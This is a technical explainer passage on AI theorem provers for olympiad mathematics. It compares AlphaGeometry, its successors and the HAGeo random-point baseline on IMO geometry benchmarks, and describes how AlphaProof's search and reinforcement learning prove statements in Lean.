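Designers still disagree about whether to include proofs in the training text. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a newer system whose training examples each contain a formal problem and its missing auxiliary constructions, but no proof. Zhu and colleagues, who built GenesisGeo, compared the two approaches. Including the proofs raised the number of problems solved from 27 to 29 on IMO-AG-30, and from 57 to 63 on a larger set of 95 IMO problems. These differences are modest but consistent with Trinh and colleagues' result.

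The first AlphaGeometry's language model was tiny by current standards, with 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. It was never trained on English. AlphaGeometry 2 uses several models built on the Gemini architecture, one of which was trained on mathematical text before it was trained on synthetic geometry. The earlier training made no difference to its score, and neither did translating the geometry examples from the formal language into English. The skill seems to come almost entirely from the synthetic theorems, not from a general model's existing knowledge.

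### Trying many candidates at once

To solve a problem, AlphaGeometry first runs DDAR on the original figure. If DDAR does not reach the goal, the language model proposes a point, the system adds it to the figure, and DDAR runs again. This continues until DDAR reaches the goal or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The system takes only points from the model and leaves all the deduction to DDAR. When Chervonyi and colleagues had AlphaGeometry 2's models write whole proofs of IMO problems, most of the steps were correct, but the models could not produce a complete proof.

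The most probable point according to the model is often the wrong one, so the system uses beam search to follow several candidates at once. In the example below, P to V are possible new points, and the numbers are the probabilities the model assigns to them. The search keeps the two best candidates at each level.

```
original figure
├── P   0.5                  keep
│   ├── S   0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20   keep
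│   └── T   0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15   drop
├── Q   0.3                  keep
│   ├── U   0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18   keep
│   └── V   0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06   drop
└── R   0.2                  drop
```

DDAR runs on every candidate before the search drops any. If none of P, Q and R leads to a proof, the search keeps P and Q, and the model proposes second points to add to each. The search ranks the resulting pairs by multiplying the probabilities along the branch. Suppose the proof needs Q and U. A program that always took the top suggestion would add P and then S and miss the proof, while the beam search finds it at the second level. If the proof needs R, the search has already dropped it and will succeed only if the model proposes R again at a later level.

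The first AlphaGeometry kept 512 candidates, generated 32 proposals from each, and went up to 16 levels deep. A full level therefore took 16,384 runs of DDAR, which is why the engine's speed matters so much.

Chervonyi and colleagues measured how much this breadth contributes, using 26 IMO problems that require auxiliary points. When AlphaGeometry 2's models gave a single answer per problem, always choosing the most probable next symbol, they solved 2 of the 26. With 32 answers per problem, drawn at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, they solved 9. Both tests left out the tree search. A single search tree solves 38 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, which is 22 more than DDAR proves alone, and the full system solves 42, or 26 more. (The 26 test problems are evidently the ones that the full system solves with extra points, so its perfect score on them is true by definition.)

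The variety of the answers matters as well as their number. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At low temperatures, too many of the 32 answers were repeats, and at high temperatures, more of them broke the rules of the formal language.

Many problems can also be solved by adding different points. Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO concerns a triangle ABC with incentre I, and asks for a proof that two seemingly unrelated angles add up to 180 degrees. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on line BI with a right angle at AEB, which creates two pairs of similar triangles that link the angles. It found this solution within 30 seconds, and the chair of the problem selection committee gave it full marks. TongGeometry, a prover from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, instead extended segment AI to a point Z with IZ = AI. *Proposing and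 solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that the official solution uses the same point.

### Searches that share their facts

For a single search tree, Chervonyi and colleagues got the best results with a beam of 128 candidates and a depth of four levels. A larger beam or more samples solved no further problems, so they ran several different searches in parallel, with several models, and let the searches exchange results. They call this a Shared Knowledge Ensemble of Search Trees.

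Suppose one search adds a point E and fails to reach the goal, but proves that four points of the original figure lie on a circle. This fact remains true if E is erased, so the search writes it to a shared database. It does not share facts about E itself, because they mean nothing in a figure without E. Every other search can use the shared fact as if it were given in the problem, so a failed search can contribute a step to another search's proof.

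In one type of search, the model proposes a single point at each node, as in the first AlphaGeometry. In another, it can propose any number of points. A third type makes the proposals more varied by fixing the first predicate of the answer, so that some must begin with an equal length and others with a circle or a perpendicular. Some searches are narrow and go ten levels deep, while others are wide and stop after four.

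AlphaGeometry 2's models also receive more information than the first model, which saw only the problem. DDAR prepares three sets of facts for them:

- S₁ contains what DDAR can derive from the problem's premises.
- S₂ contains what it can derive if it also assumes the goal.
- S₃ contains everything that holds numerically in the drawing.

Each set includes the one before it, so the system gives the language model S₁ and then only the facts that each later set adds. In the altitude example, without D and E, S₁ includes the fact that the angle from BH to CH equals the angle from AC to AB. Assuming the goal, that AH is perpendicular to BC, adds the fact that the angle from AH to AB equals the angle from BC to CH. A contestant working backwards from the conclusion collects similar facts to see what would have to be true. Facts that appear only in S₃ hold in the drawing, but DDAR cannot derive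 them even with the goal assumed, so they may indicate where a new point is needed. The proof remains valid because the assumed facts serve only as hints and DDAR still has to derive the goal from the premises.

The resulting constructions can look very strange. One problem on the 2009 IMO shortlist (the list from which the contest's problems are chosen) concerns a triangle ABC with incentre I. The task is to prove that if the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle, then ABC is also equilateral. Chervonyi and colleagues knew of no earlier solution without heavy calculation or a proof by contradiction, and did not expect the system to solve it. AlphaGeometry 2 added 13 points, nine of them centres of circles, and then completed the proof using only angles and ratios.

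### Other choices of data and guidance

Several later systems still divide the work between model and engine but train and search differently. One is Seed-Geometry, the geometry half of the system in ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover* (2025).

| System | Training figures | Training examples | Value model | Model sees the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Random | 100 million, 9% with auxiliary points | No | No |
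| AlphaGeometry 2 | Random | 300 million, 50% with auxiliary points | No | Some of its models |
| TongGeometry | Guided by 196 olympiad problems | 6.7 billion, all with auxiliary points | Yes | No |
| Seed-Geometry | Guided by over 20 years of olympiad problems | 230 million, all with auxiliary points | Tested and dropped | No |
| GenesisGeo | Random | 1 million, all with auxiliary points | No | Yes |

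Chervonyi and colleagues used random figures to keep human problems out of the training data and to reach theorems that people have not explored. Zhang and colleagues wanted figures that look more like olympiad problems, so they guided the generation of new figures with statistics from 196 real ones. Their search ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days and produced 6.7 billion problems, of which about 4.1 billion are symmetric. The team submitted ten problems to competitions. One became the only geometry problem in a Beijing round of China's 2024 high school league, and two made the shortlist of an American olympiad.

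Guidance of this kind makes the test results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues evaluated TongGeometry on IMO-AG-30 and on 225 problems they took from the same pool that supplied the statistics. They report that none of the 225 appears in the training data, but those problems influenced which figures the system trained on, so a high score on them is weaker evidence than a high score on unrelated problems.

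TongGeometry has a second network, a value model, which estimates how many steps remain in the proof. Ordinary beam search ranks candidates by how probable the model finds them, which doesn't measure how close they are to a proof. Adding the value model raised TongGeometry's score from 28 to 30 on IMO-AG-30 and from 177 to 183 on the 225 problems. ByteDance's team also trained a value model, but found that its estimates could be badly wrong and that it could harm the results in an extensive search. These findings are compatible because the two systems had different computing resources. Zhang and colleagues worked with 32 processor cores and one graphics card, so it helped to choose carefully which candidates to test. Seed-Geometry's engine is about 100 times as fast as TongGeometry's and runs on a distributed system, so it can test a candidate instead of predicting how it will turn out.

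Seed-Geometry's model is given the figure but not the goal, and it proposes points that tend to be useful in figures of that kind. ByteDance's team found that this made both training and solving more manageable. AlphaGeometry 2 instead gives its model a set of facts derived from the goal, yet the two systems' scores on IMO-AG-50 are within one problem of each other. Perhaps the figure alone narrows the choice of points a great deal. A contestant who sees an incentre, for example, will think of the points where the inscribed circle touches the sides before reading what there is to prove.

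Human solvers nearly always work from a drawing, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that models without one lacked useful information. Their program draws a diagram for each synthetic problem, and GenesisGeo's 2-billion-parameter vision-language model trains on both the text and the diagram. It solved 29 problems on IMO-AG-30 and 63 on the set of 95, while a version trained on text alone solved 28 and 59. The diagrams may not explain all of this gain, because the better version also trained on an additional kind of task. A version trained only on the tasks with diagrams solved 27 and 57, fewer than the text-only version.

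Chervonyi and colleagues also tried a model that used diagrams. It brought no improvement on its own, but it was useful in the ensemble because it proposed slightly different points from the other models. They suggest that olympiad diagrams are too crowded for current image processing, and note that the text already contains much of the same information. Many strong contestants solve geometry problems by calculation, with little help from the picture.

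All these systems have difficulty proposing several new points that work only in combination. Zhang and colleagues report that TongGeometry fails on such problems, and attribute this to the training data, in which examples become exponentially rarer as the number of new points grows. About 90% of GenesisGeo's training problems need only one new point. When solving a problem, Zhu and colleagues rewrite it after each addition so that the new point appears to be part of the original problem. The model then always has to propose one missing point, which is the most common task in its training. ByteDance's team also found that asking for one point at a time worked much better than asking for the whole sequence at once.

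A long list of added points can also reflect an inefficient search. AlphaGeometry 2's proof of Problem 6 from the 2008 IMO adds 13 points, while Zhu and colleagues found a proof that adds only two.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, depart further from the original design by letting the language model direct the search, whereas AlphaGeometry's model only supplies candidates to a fixed search procedure. Their system, InternGeometry, proposes intermediate statements as well as points, and uses the engine's results to decide what to try next, often over more than 200 rounds on one problem. A memory component keeps track of earlier attempts. Unlike AlphaGeometry 2, InternGeometry is trained with reinforcement learning, on synthetic problems that become harder from stage to stage.

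## How much the learned part adds in geometry

AlphaGeometry's engine solves 14 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 on its own and 25 when a language model suggests points to add to the diagram. The 11-problem difference measures the language model's contribution only if nothing simpler could have supplied those points. In December 2025, Duan and colleagues tested this by adding points at random, without a neural network, and also solved 25.

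### Scores on past IMO problems

The table shows published scores in order of IMO-AG-30. "No" in the second column means that the system has no neural network.

| Solver | Neural network | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine | No | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-written recipes | No | 18 | – |
| *Average bronze medallist* | | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with Wu's method | No | 21 | – |
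| Euclid-Omni | Yes | 22 | – |
| *Average silver medallist* | | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 | 27 |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 | – |
| *Average gold medallist* | | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 | – |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | – |
| GenesisGeo | Yes | 29 | – |
| TongGeometry | Yes | 30 | – |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | Yes | 30 | 43 |
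| InternGeometry | Yes | – | 44 |

(Duan and colleagues give AlphaGeometry 24 instead of 25 because they found a faulty step in one proof.)

Trinh and colleagues based the human averages on contest marks divided by seven, so a contestant who got 4 points out of 7 counts as having solved 0.57 of a problem. A machine gets either 0 or 1 on each problem.

The comparison is rough and biased in both directions. Contestants read the problems in ordinary language and have a time limit, while AlphaGeometry received problems translated by hand and had 10,000 processors to share among the 30 problems. Medallists could earn marks on the six problems in IMO-AG-50 that AlphaGeometry 2's language cannot express, where the program scores zero. The medallists' averages are also slightly inflated, because their marks on these same problems helped them win their medals. A human gold medal also requires algebra,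 number theory and combinatorics.

In their essay *AlphaGeometry2*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call the program very impressive but reject the "gold-medalist" label, because translating the problems by hand skips an essential part of the contest. Their main complaint is that the program's scope is narrow. Many basic geometric concepts never appear in IMO problems, so a language built for the IMO cannot express many problems that a good school student would find easy.

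Higher scores don't necessarily come from better learning, either. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 15 more of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50 than its predecessor, but the first system's formal language could express only about 33 of them. The first AlphaGeometry therefore couldn't have attempted at least nine of the newly solved problems. Chervonyi and colleagues also measured progress mainly on IMO problems during development, which tends to inflate the final score. AlphaGeometry 2 was also tested on 30 of the hardest IMO shortlist problems, none of which had appeared at an IMO, and solved 20.

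IMO-AG-50 no longer separates the best systems. In Zhao and colleagues' problem-by-problem comparison, AlphaGeometry 2, Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry get different results on only five of the 50 problems. InternGeometry solved all 44 problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language can express.

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, took a different route that relies less on extra points. A general language model plans a proof in Lean, splits it into smaller goals, and turns some of them into polynomial equations. If the known facts say that polynomials *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are zero and the goal is that *q* is zero, a computer algebra program looks for multipliers *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ such that

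*q* = *c*₁*p*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*p*ₙ.

In the earlier right-triangle example, *q* was −*a*(2*x* − *a*) and the known fact was 2*x* − *a* = 0, so the multiplier was −*a*. Lean checks the identity, so nobody has to trust the algebra program. MechGeo proved 29 of 43 past IMO problems from its own translations. It showed that its other 14 translations were false as stated, and proved those problems after experts corrected the statements. It also proved Problem 2 from the 2026 IMO.

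### The language model without the engine

AlphaGeometry 2's models train on complete proofs, so Chervonyi and colleagues tested whether the models could prove problems without DDAR. They had the models attempt 32 complete proofs of each IMO problem. To check each step separately, they gave a fresh copy of DDAR only the facts the step cited and the one rule it named. The step passed if DDAR could derive its conclusion and the conclusion held in the drawing.

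The models made few grammatical mistakes, and small models did about as well as large ones. They got most steps right but never a whole proof, which is less surprising when proofs are long. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, a 50-step proof would be entirely right only about 8% of the time, even with the right points in the figure.

Chervonyi and colleagues took the result as some support for the idea that language models could eventually do without external tools. General models have since written complete olympiad proofs in ordinary language. In AlphaGeometry 2, though, the models contribute the points, so the models' value depends on how hard it is to find good points by other means.

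### Random points

Duan and colleagues use a simple random baseline that adds six randomly chosen constructions to the figure and runs the engine. If no proof appears, it goes back to the original figure and tries six others, up to 4,096 times. The whole experiment ran on one machine with 64 CPU cores.

A made-up example shows why random search can work. Suppose a figure allows 5,000 possible constructions, the proof needs one particular point, and each attempt has a 6 in 5,000 chance of including it. Then 4,096 attempts will find it about 99% of the time. If the proof needs two particular points, the chance that at least one of those attempts includes both falls to about 0.5%. Random search should therefore do well on problems that need one extra point, or that many different points would solve, and very badly on problems that need a specific combination.

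HAGeo, the full system, improves these odds by shortening the list. It measures the drawing to find points that lie on more lines or circles than their definition requires. For example, let H be the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet. The midpoint of AH is defined by A and H alone, but in the drawing it also lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, which makes it a promising candidate. HAGeo applies the same test to intersections, reflections and the feet of perpendiculars, and adds some random constructions. If this cut the list from 5,000 candidates to 200, the chance of finding a particular pair in 4,096 attempts would rise from 0.5% to about 95%.

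The measurements are only hints, like the facts from the drawing that AlphaGeometry 2 gives its language models. A good language model also has much the same effect as HAGeo's filter, since it concentrates the search on a few likely points.

HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked its proofs. It also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 IMOs in under 20 seconds each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the same 2024 problem within 30 seconds at the IMO.

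These results change how to interpret AlphaGeometry's original comparison. Trinh and colleagues had also tested hand-written recipes, which solved only 18 problems and made the language model's 25 seem a large advance. Their test had ample computing power, with 250 parallel workers running for an hour and a half. Duan and colleagues attribute the low score to the recipes, which added points only in a few fixed patterns. HAGeo's engine also differs from AlphaGeometry's, for example in allowing two names for the same point, which may explain part of the gap.

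Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts see "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry 2's solutions. Marcus would call them novel or different. The random baseline supports his more modest description, at least for proofs with one or two unusual points, because a large search tries many points that no contestant would think of and keeps whichever one works. But Marcus's essay also describes the language model as AlphaGeometry's major innovation, and says that for decades nobody had found a really good way to add points. HAGeo shows that there was a good way to do it without machine learning.

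### A harder set of 409 problems

Duan and colleagues regard IMO-AG-30 as too small and too easy to show what a system can do. The IMO usually puts its hardest problems in positions 3 and 6 and its easiest in positions 1 and 4. Only six of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 come from positions 3 and 6, while 16 come from positions 1 and 4. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems in total, three of those six hard ones and 22 of the other 24.

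Duan and colleagues therefore built HAGeo-409. They collected more than 2,000 olympiad geometry problems, translated those that their language could express, and kept the ones that users of a Chinese olympiad app had rated for difficulty. The ratings run from 1 to 7 and average 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. In the table, HAGeo and the random baseline each had 2,048 attempts per problem, which Duan and colleagues considered roughly equal to AlphaGeometry's search.

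| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

The language model's advantage over random search does not grow as the problems get harder, as it should if the model supplied insight that random search lacks. On the 136 problems rated 4 or above, AlphaGeometry and the random baseline each solved 15. With 8,192 attempts, random points solved 218 problems in total and HAGeo solved 287, but HAGeo solved only nine of the 65 problems rated 5 or above.

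AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage in this test. Duan and colleagues cut its beam from 512 candidates to 16 and its depth from 16 levels to eight so that it would finish in an hour and a half on one machine. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, a beam of eight reduced the score on IMO-AG-30 from 25 to 21. If the smaller search lowered the score by the same proportion here, the full AlphaGeometry would solve about 210 problems, roughly as many as random points but far fewer than HAGeo.

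The engines also differed in speed, and the test stopped every run after 60 seconds. At the speeds Duan and colleagues measured on IMO-AG-30, 4,096 runs on 64 cores would take about 46 minutes with AlphaGeometry's engine and two minutes with HAGeo's. A faster engine helps little on the original figure, but it makes crude guessing about what to add to it practical.

In a test by Zhu and colleagues on nearly the same problem set, AlphaGeometry solved only 112 problems, with a wider but shallower search and an hour per problem. That is 65 fewer than in the other test, a difference more than twice the gap between AlphaGeometry and random points, so the exact totals deserve little weight.

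### The same engine with and without a model

A fair test of the language model would keep the engine fixed and change only the source of the points. Zhu and colleagues come closest in a 2026 version of their GenesisGeo report. They did not have HAGeo's code, so they reimplemented its sampling method and ran it on several engines. The table shows the results for GenesisGeo's engine.

| Source of extra points | IMO-AG-30 | 95 IMO problems | HAGeo-409 |
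|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo-style sampling, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

(For HAGeo-409, Zhu and colleagues left out five problems that AlphaGeometry's language does not support.)

The better model added 175 problems to the engine's score on HAGeo-409, compared with 167 for sampling without any model. The text-only model did no better than sampling on either of the larger sets. Zhu and colleagues warn that the search budgets are not directly comparable. The models may well have had the larger budget, because a full search of the size they used allows more than 30,000 runs of the engine. But more sampling would probably not have helped much, since going from 2,048 to 8,192 attempts added only six problems.

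With the sampling method, AlphaGeometry 2's engine solved 25 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, up from 15 without it. The complete AlphaGeometry 2 solves all 30. By this measure, its language models and much larger search together add five problems to what simple sampling achieves, whereas a comparison with the bare engine suggests they add 15.

Part of what the models learn also seems easy to learn. On the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone solves 16, and a single search tree with a fully trained model solves 38. After only 250 training steps, the system already solved 27, which is half of that improvement.

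*Euclid-Omni* (August 2026) shows that training on the right data still matters. Its engine, Euclidea, solves 16 problems in IMO-AG-30 on its own and 17 with points suggested by GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older general models. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 100,000 synthetic problems, it solves 22, one more than AlphaGeometry did when trained on 20 million. However, random sampling solved more than 22 on every engine that Zhu and colleagues tried, and *Euclid-Omni* reports no random baseline for its own engine.

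InternGeometry provides better evidence that learning helps. It solved 22 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50 after an initial round of training on 7,000 examples, and 44 after reinforcement learning, with the same engine and number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues also found that the order of the training problems mattered. The system solved 38 when trained on the same problems in no particular order. It solved 24 when trained on hard problems alone, because it succeeded too rarely to learn from them. When the trained system could add points but not propose intermediate statements, it solved 35. Much of its skill therefore lies in deciding what to prove on the way to the goal, and adding random points cannot replace that.

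InternGeometry's solution to Problem 6 of 2018, one of the two that AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve, shows what the learned part adds. Given a quadrilateral ABCD, InternGeometry placed a point T on AC to make two angles at D equal, added the intersection of two circles, and then reflected T in each of the four sides. The reflections are useless without T, and a random search would almost never find all six points together. However, InternGeometry's engine includes some theorems that AlphaGeometry 2's lacks, and these may have made the proof easier.

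On most of the problems in IMO-AG-30, a fast engine and many guesses that each take little compute can replace the language model. Learning probably matters most when a proof needs several points that depend on one another, and the set contains few such problems. The 65 hardest problems in HAGeo-409 would be good for measuring the difference, but outside researchers cannot run AlphaGeometry 2 or Seed-Geometry on them because, as Zhu and colleagues note, neither team has released its trained models.

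## How AlphaProof learns to prove statements in Lean

Random guesses can replace much of the language model's output in geometry, but a Lean proof allows far more choices at each step. A step is a line of code that may cite any theorem in Mathlib and contain any expression, and nearly all random text would produce an error. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built in 2024 and described in detail in November 2025, learns which lines are worth trying. Its method comes from AlphaZero, the company's earlier program that taught itself to play chess, shogi and Go.

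### A game for one player

Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a game. The position is Lean's proof state, and a move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or the new position. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so a proof with five tactics in a row scores −5, and the shortest proof gets the best score. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

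Scientific American described AlphaProof as repeatedly competing against itself, but that is how AlphaZero learned board games. AlphaProof has no opponent.

Some of these games are very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO gives four numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) · *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ < 1.

The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper includes a proof by AlphaProof that has only two main tactics. The first cites a library theorem about weighted averages to show that *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*², which replaces the powers with a polynomial. The second is `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic that tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones. AlphaProof gives it several expressions as hints, including the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c* and *c* − *d*. AlphaProof receives the same penalty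 for each tactic regardless of length, so one dense line is penalised less than several clear ones.

Scoring gets more complicated when a proof branches. To prove "P and Q", for example, a tactic can split the goal into two subgoals, P and Q, which need separate proofs. Suppose there are two ways to split a theorem:

| | Tactics needed in each branch | Score by sum | Score by longest branch |
|---|---|---|---|
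| Even split | 5 and 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Uneven split | 1 and 8 | −9 | −8 |

(Both scores leave out the splitting tactic, which costs one point either way.)

AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so it favours the even split, even though the uneven split needs fewer tactics in total. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the branches is the more natural choice, but they wanted to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty, which make the search much easier. If every state allowed three plausible tactics, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences of eight tactics, but only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 for two separate branches of five.

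To work on one branch at a time, the software temporarily fills the other subgoals with a placeholder. The standard version of Lean therefore checks each finished proof again. This check also confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms, which rules out any leftover placeholder.

### The network and the search

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the proof state as text and has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy suggests six tactics at a time. The value estimates how many more tactics the longest remaining branch will need, much as TongGeometry's value model estimates the number of steps left in a geometry proof.

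A tree search uses both outputs. It begins with the theorem and repeats the same round, called a simulation, many times:

1. It follows promising tactics down the tree until it reaches a state it has not yet explored.
2. The network suggests six tactics for that state, and Lean runs them. The search discards any that fail and merges any that lead to the same new state.
3. The network estimates the difficulty of the state, and the search uses this number to update its scores for all the tactics on the path that led there.

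At each state along the way, the search picks the tactic with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *π*^(1/*τ*) · √*N* / (*n* + 1).

*Q* estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. If an estimated *k* tactics remain, *Q* is 0.99 to the power *k* − 1, so it is 1 when one tactic remains and about 0.61 when 50 remain. The rest of the formula is a bonus that favours tactics the search has rarely tried. *N* counts all the visits to tactics from this state and *n* the visits to this particular one, so the bonus shrinks each time the search tries the tactic. The factor *c* grows slowly with the number of visits to the state, and *π* is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic.

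The number *τ* reduces the differences between these probabilities. AlphaProof sets it to 200, so a tactic 50 times as probable as another gets a bonus only 2% larger. The policy therefore affects the search almost entirely through the tactics it suggests. Once those tactics are in the tree, their ranking depends mostly on the estimates of remaining length.

Six suggestions may not include the right one, so the network generates six more if the search keeps returning to a state. At the published settings, this happens after about 2,150 visits. When a goal splits into subgoals, the search picks the one that looks hardest. The split is useful only if every subgoal has a proof, so it is better to find out early if one is hopeless.

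AlphaProof can return to any earlier state, so it keeps a single search tree for the entire attempt. It doesn't commit to any step until it has a complete proof, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to each move in a board game and continue from there.

### From reading code to finding proofs

The network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code and mathematics, which it went through roughly 50 times. Hubert and colleagues left out all Lean code to keep formal proofs of the test problems out of the training data. The data may still have included ordinary-language solutions to some old contest problems.

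Next, the network learned from about 300,000 steps in the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired a proof state with the tactic that a person had used there. This taught the network Lean's syntax, and the lengths of the proofs gave it a first idea of difficulty. The stage was cheap, at about 10 TPU-days. (A TPU is Google's specialised AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

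Most of AlphaProof's skill comes from the reinforcement learning that followed. This training requires a large supply of statements to prove, and people have written relatively few in Lean. A version of Gemini therefore translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong, and nobody knew in advance which statements were true, so AlphaProof tried to prove a statement about half the time and the other half tried to disprove it by proving its negation. AlphaProof could therefore still train on a mistranslation that turned a true theorem into a false statement.

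A scheduling program, the matchmaker, chose which statements AlphaProof attempted. It gave full priority to statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. Statements that AlphaProof kept failing on got a tenth of that priority, and those it reliably proved got a thousandth. The matchmaker dropped a statement once AlphaProof disproved it. Each attempt started with a budget of 250 simulations, which grew by 17% for every recent failure, up to 16,000. Prioritising statements this way has a similar effect to InternGeometry's staged training, because as AlphaProof improves, the statements it solves only some of the time become harder.

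The network then trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some of the human steps from Mathlib, but not on failed attempts. The search can find proofs that the network's top suggestions alone would miss. After training on such a proof, the network is more likely to suggest that proof's steps immediately, so the next search can go further with the same amount of computation. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, a share that earlier versions could not reach even with far longer searches.

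This loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000.

It isn't clear how much of AlphaProof's success depends on tree search. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion among Lean users started by a member of the AlphaProof team, Stanislas Polu, who had worked on earlier neural provers, said he had tried hard to get an advantage from this kind of search. He was never convinced that it beat the simpler method of sampling proofs directly from a model and retraining it on the ones that work. Hubert and colleagues show that a given network solves more problems with more search, but they do not compare their training method with the simpler one.

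### Training again on a single problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem itself, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A general Gemini model writes variants of the problem in Lean, guided by 791 examples. Some variants are simpler or more general than the original, and others are possible intermediate steps or analogies. Another program makes small systematic changes to the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants are then used to generate more, and repeating this for up to 15 rounds produces hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these variants and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time.

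Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO shows why this might help. It asks for all real numbers *α* such that, for every positive whole number *n*, the sum

⌊*α*⌋ + ⌊2*α*⌋ + … + ⌊*nα*⌋

is a multiple of *n*. Here ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even whole numbers.

A simpler variant (invented here as an illustration) is to prove that no *α* between 0 and 1 works. Take the first *n* for which *nα* is at least 1. All the earlier terms are 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of *n* because *n* is at least 2. The same idea helps with the full problem, because subtracting an even number from *α* changes the sum by a multiple of *n*, so only values of *α* between −1 and 1 need to be considered. A system that has proved the variant has already used one of the main steps.

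Hubert and colleagues tested both ways of using more computing time. Their IMO set contains all 258 past problems outside geometry, and their Putnam set contains 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Average computing per problem | All IMO | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 | 27.9 |
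| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 56.1 |

Longer search added 10.5 percentage points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. Test-time training then added about 15 more on each. These were very strong results when they appeared. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an openly available prover from 2025, had solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. AlphaProof also solved 99.6% of miniF2F, an easier set of high-school contest problems. Hubert and colleagues had corrected errors in that set, so this score is not strictly comparable with those of other provers.

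The published figures don't settle whether test-time training beats a search that uses the same amount of computing, because the largest training budget was 1,000 times the largest search budget. With search budgets between two minutes and 12 hours of TPU time, the share of IMO problems solved rose by a little over four percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing. If that rate had continued up to 500 TPU-days, search alone would have reached about 56%, compared with 58.3% for test-time training. On the Putnam problems, it would have reached about 53%, compared with 56.1%. The gains from search might well have levelled off before then, in which case the advantage of test-time training would be larger.

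Neither method did much for combinatorics. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved only about a fifth of the IMO's combinatorics problems.

### The 2024 olympiad

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO problems, which nobody outside the contest had seen beforehand. They stopped its main training and fixed all its settings before the organisers released the problems. They arranged for two mathematicians to mark any solutions by the official rules: Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee. Both had won IMO gold medals as students.

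Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. AlphaProof couldn't attempt the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked much of the necessary vocabulary, including inscribed circles, so AlphaGeometry 2 handled it.

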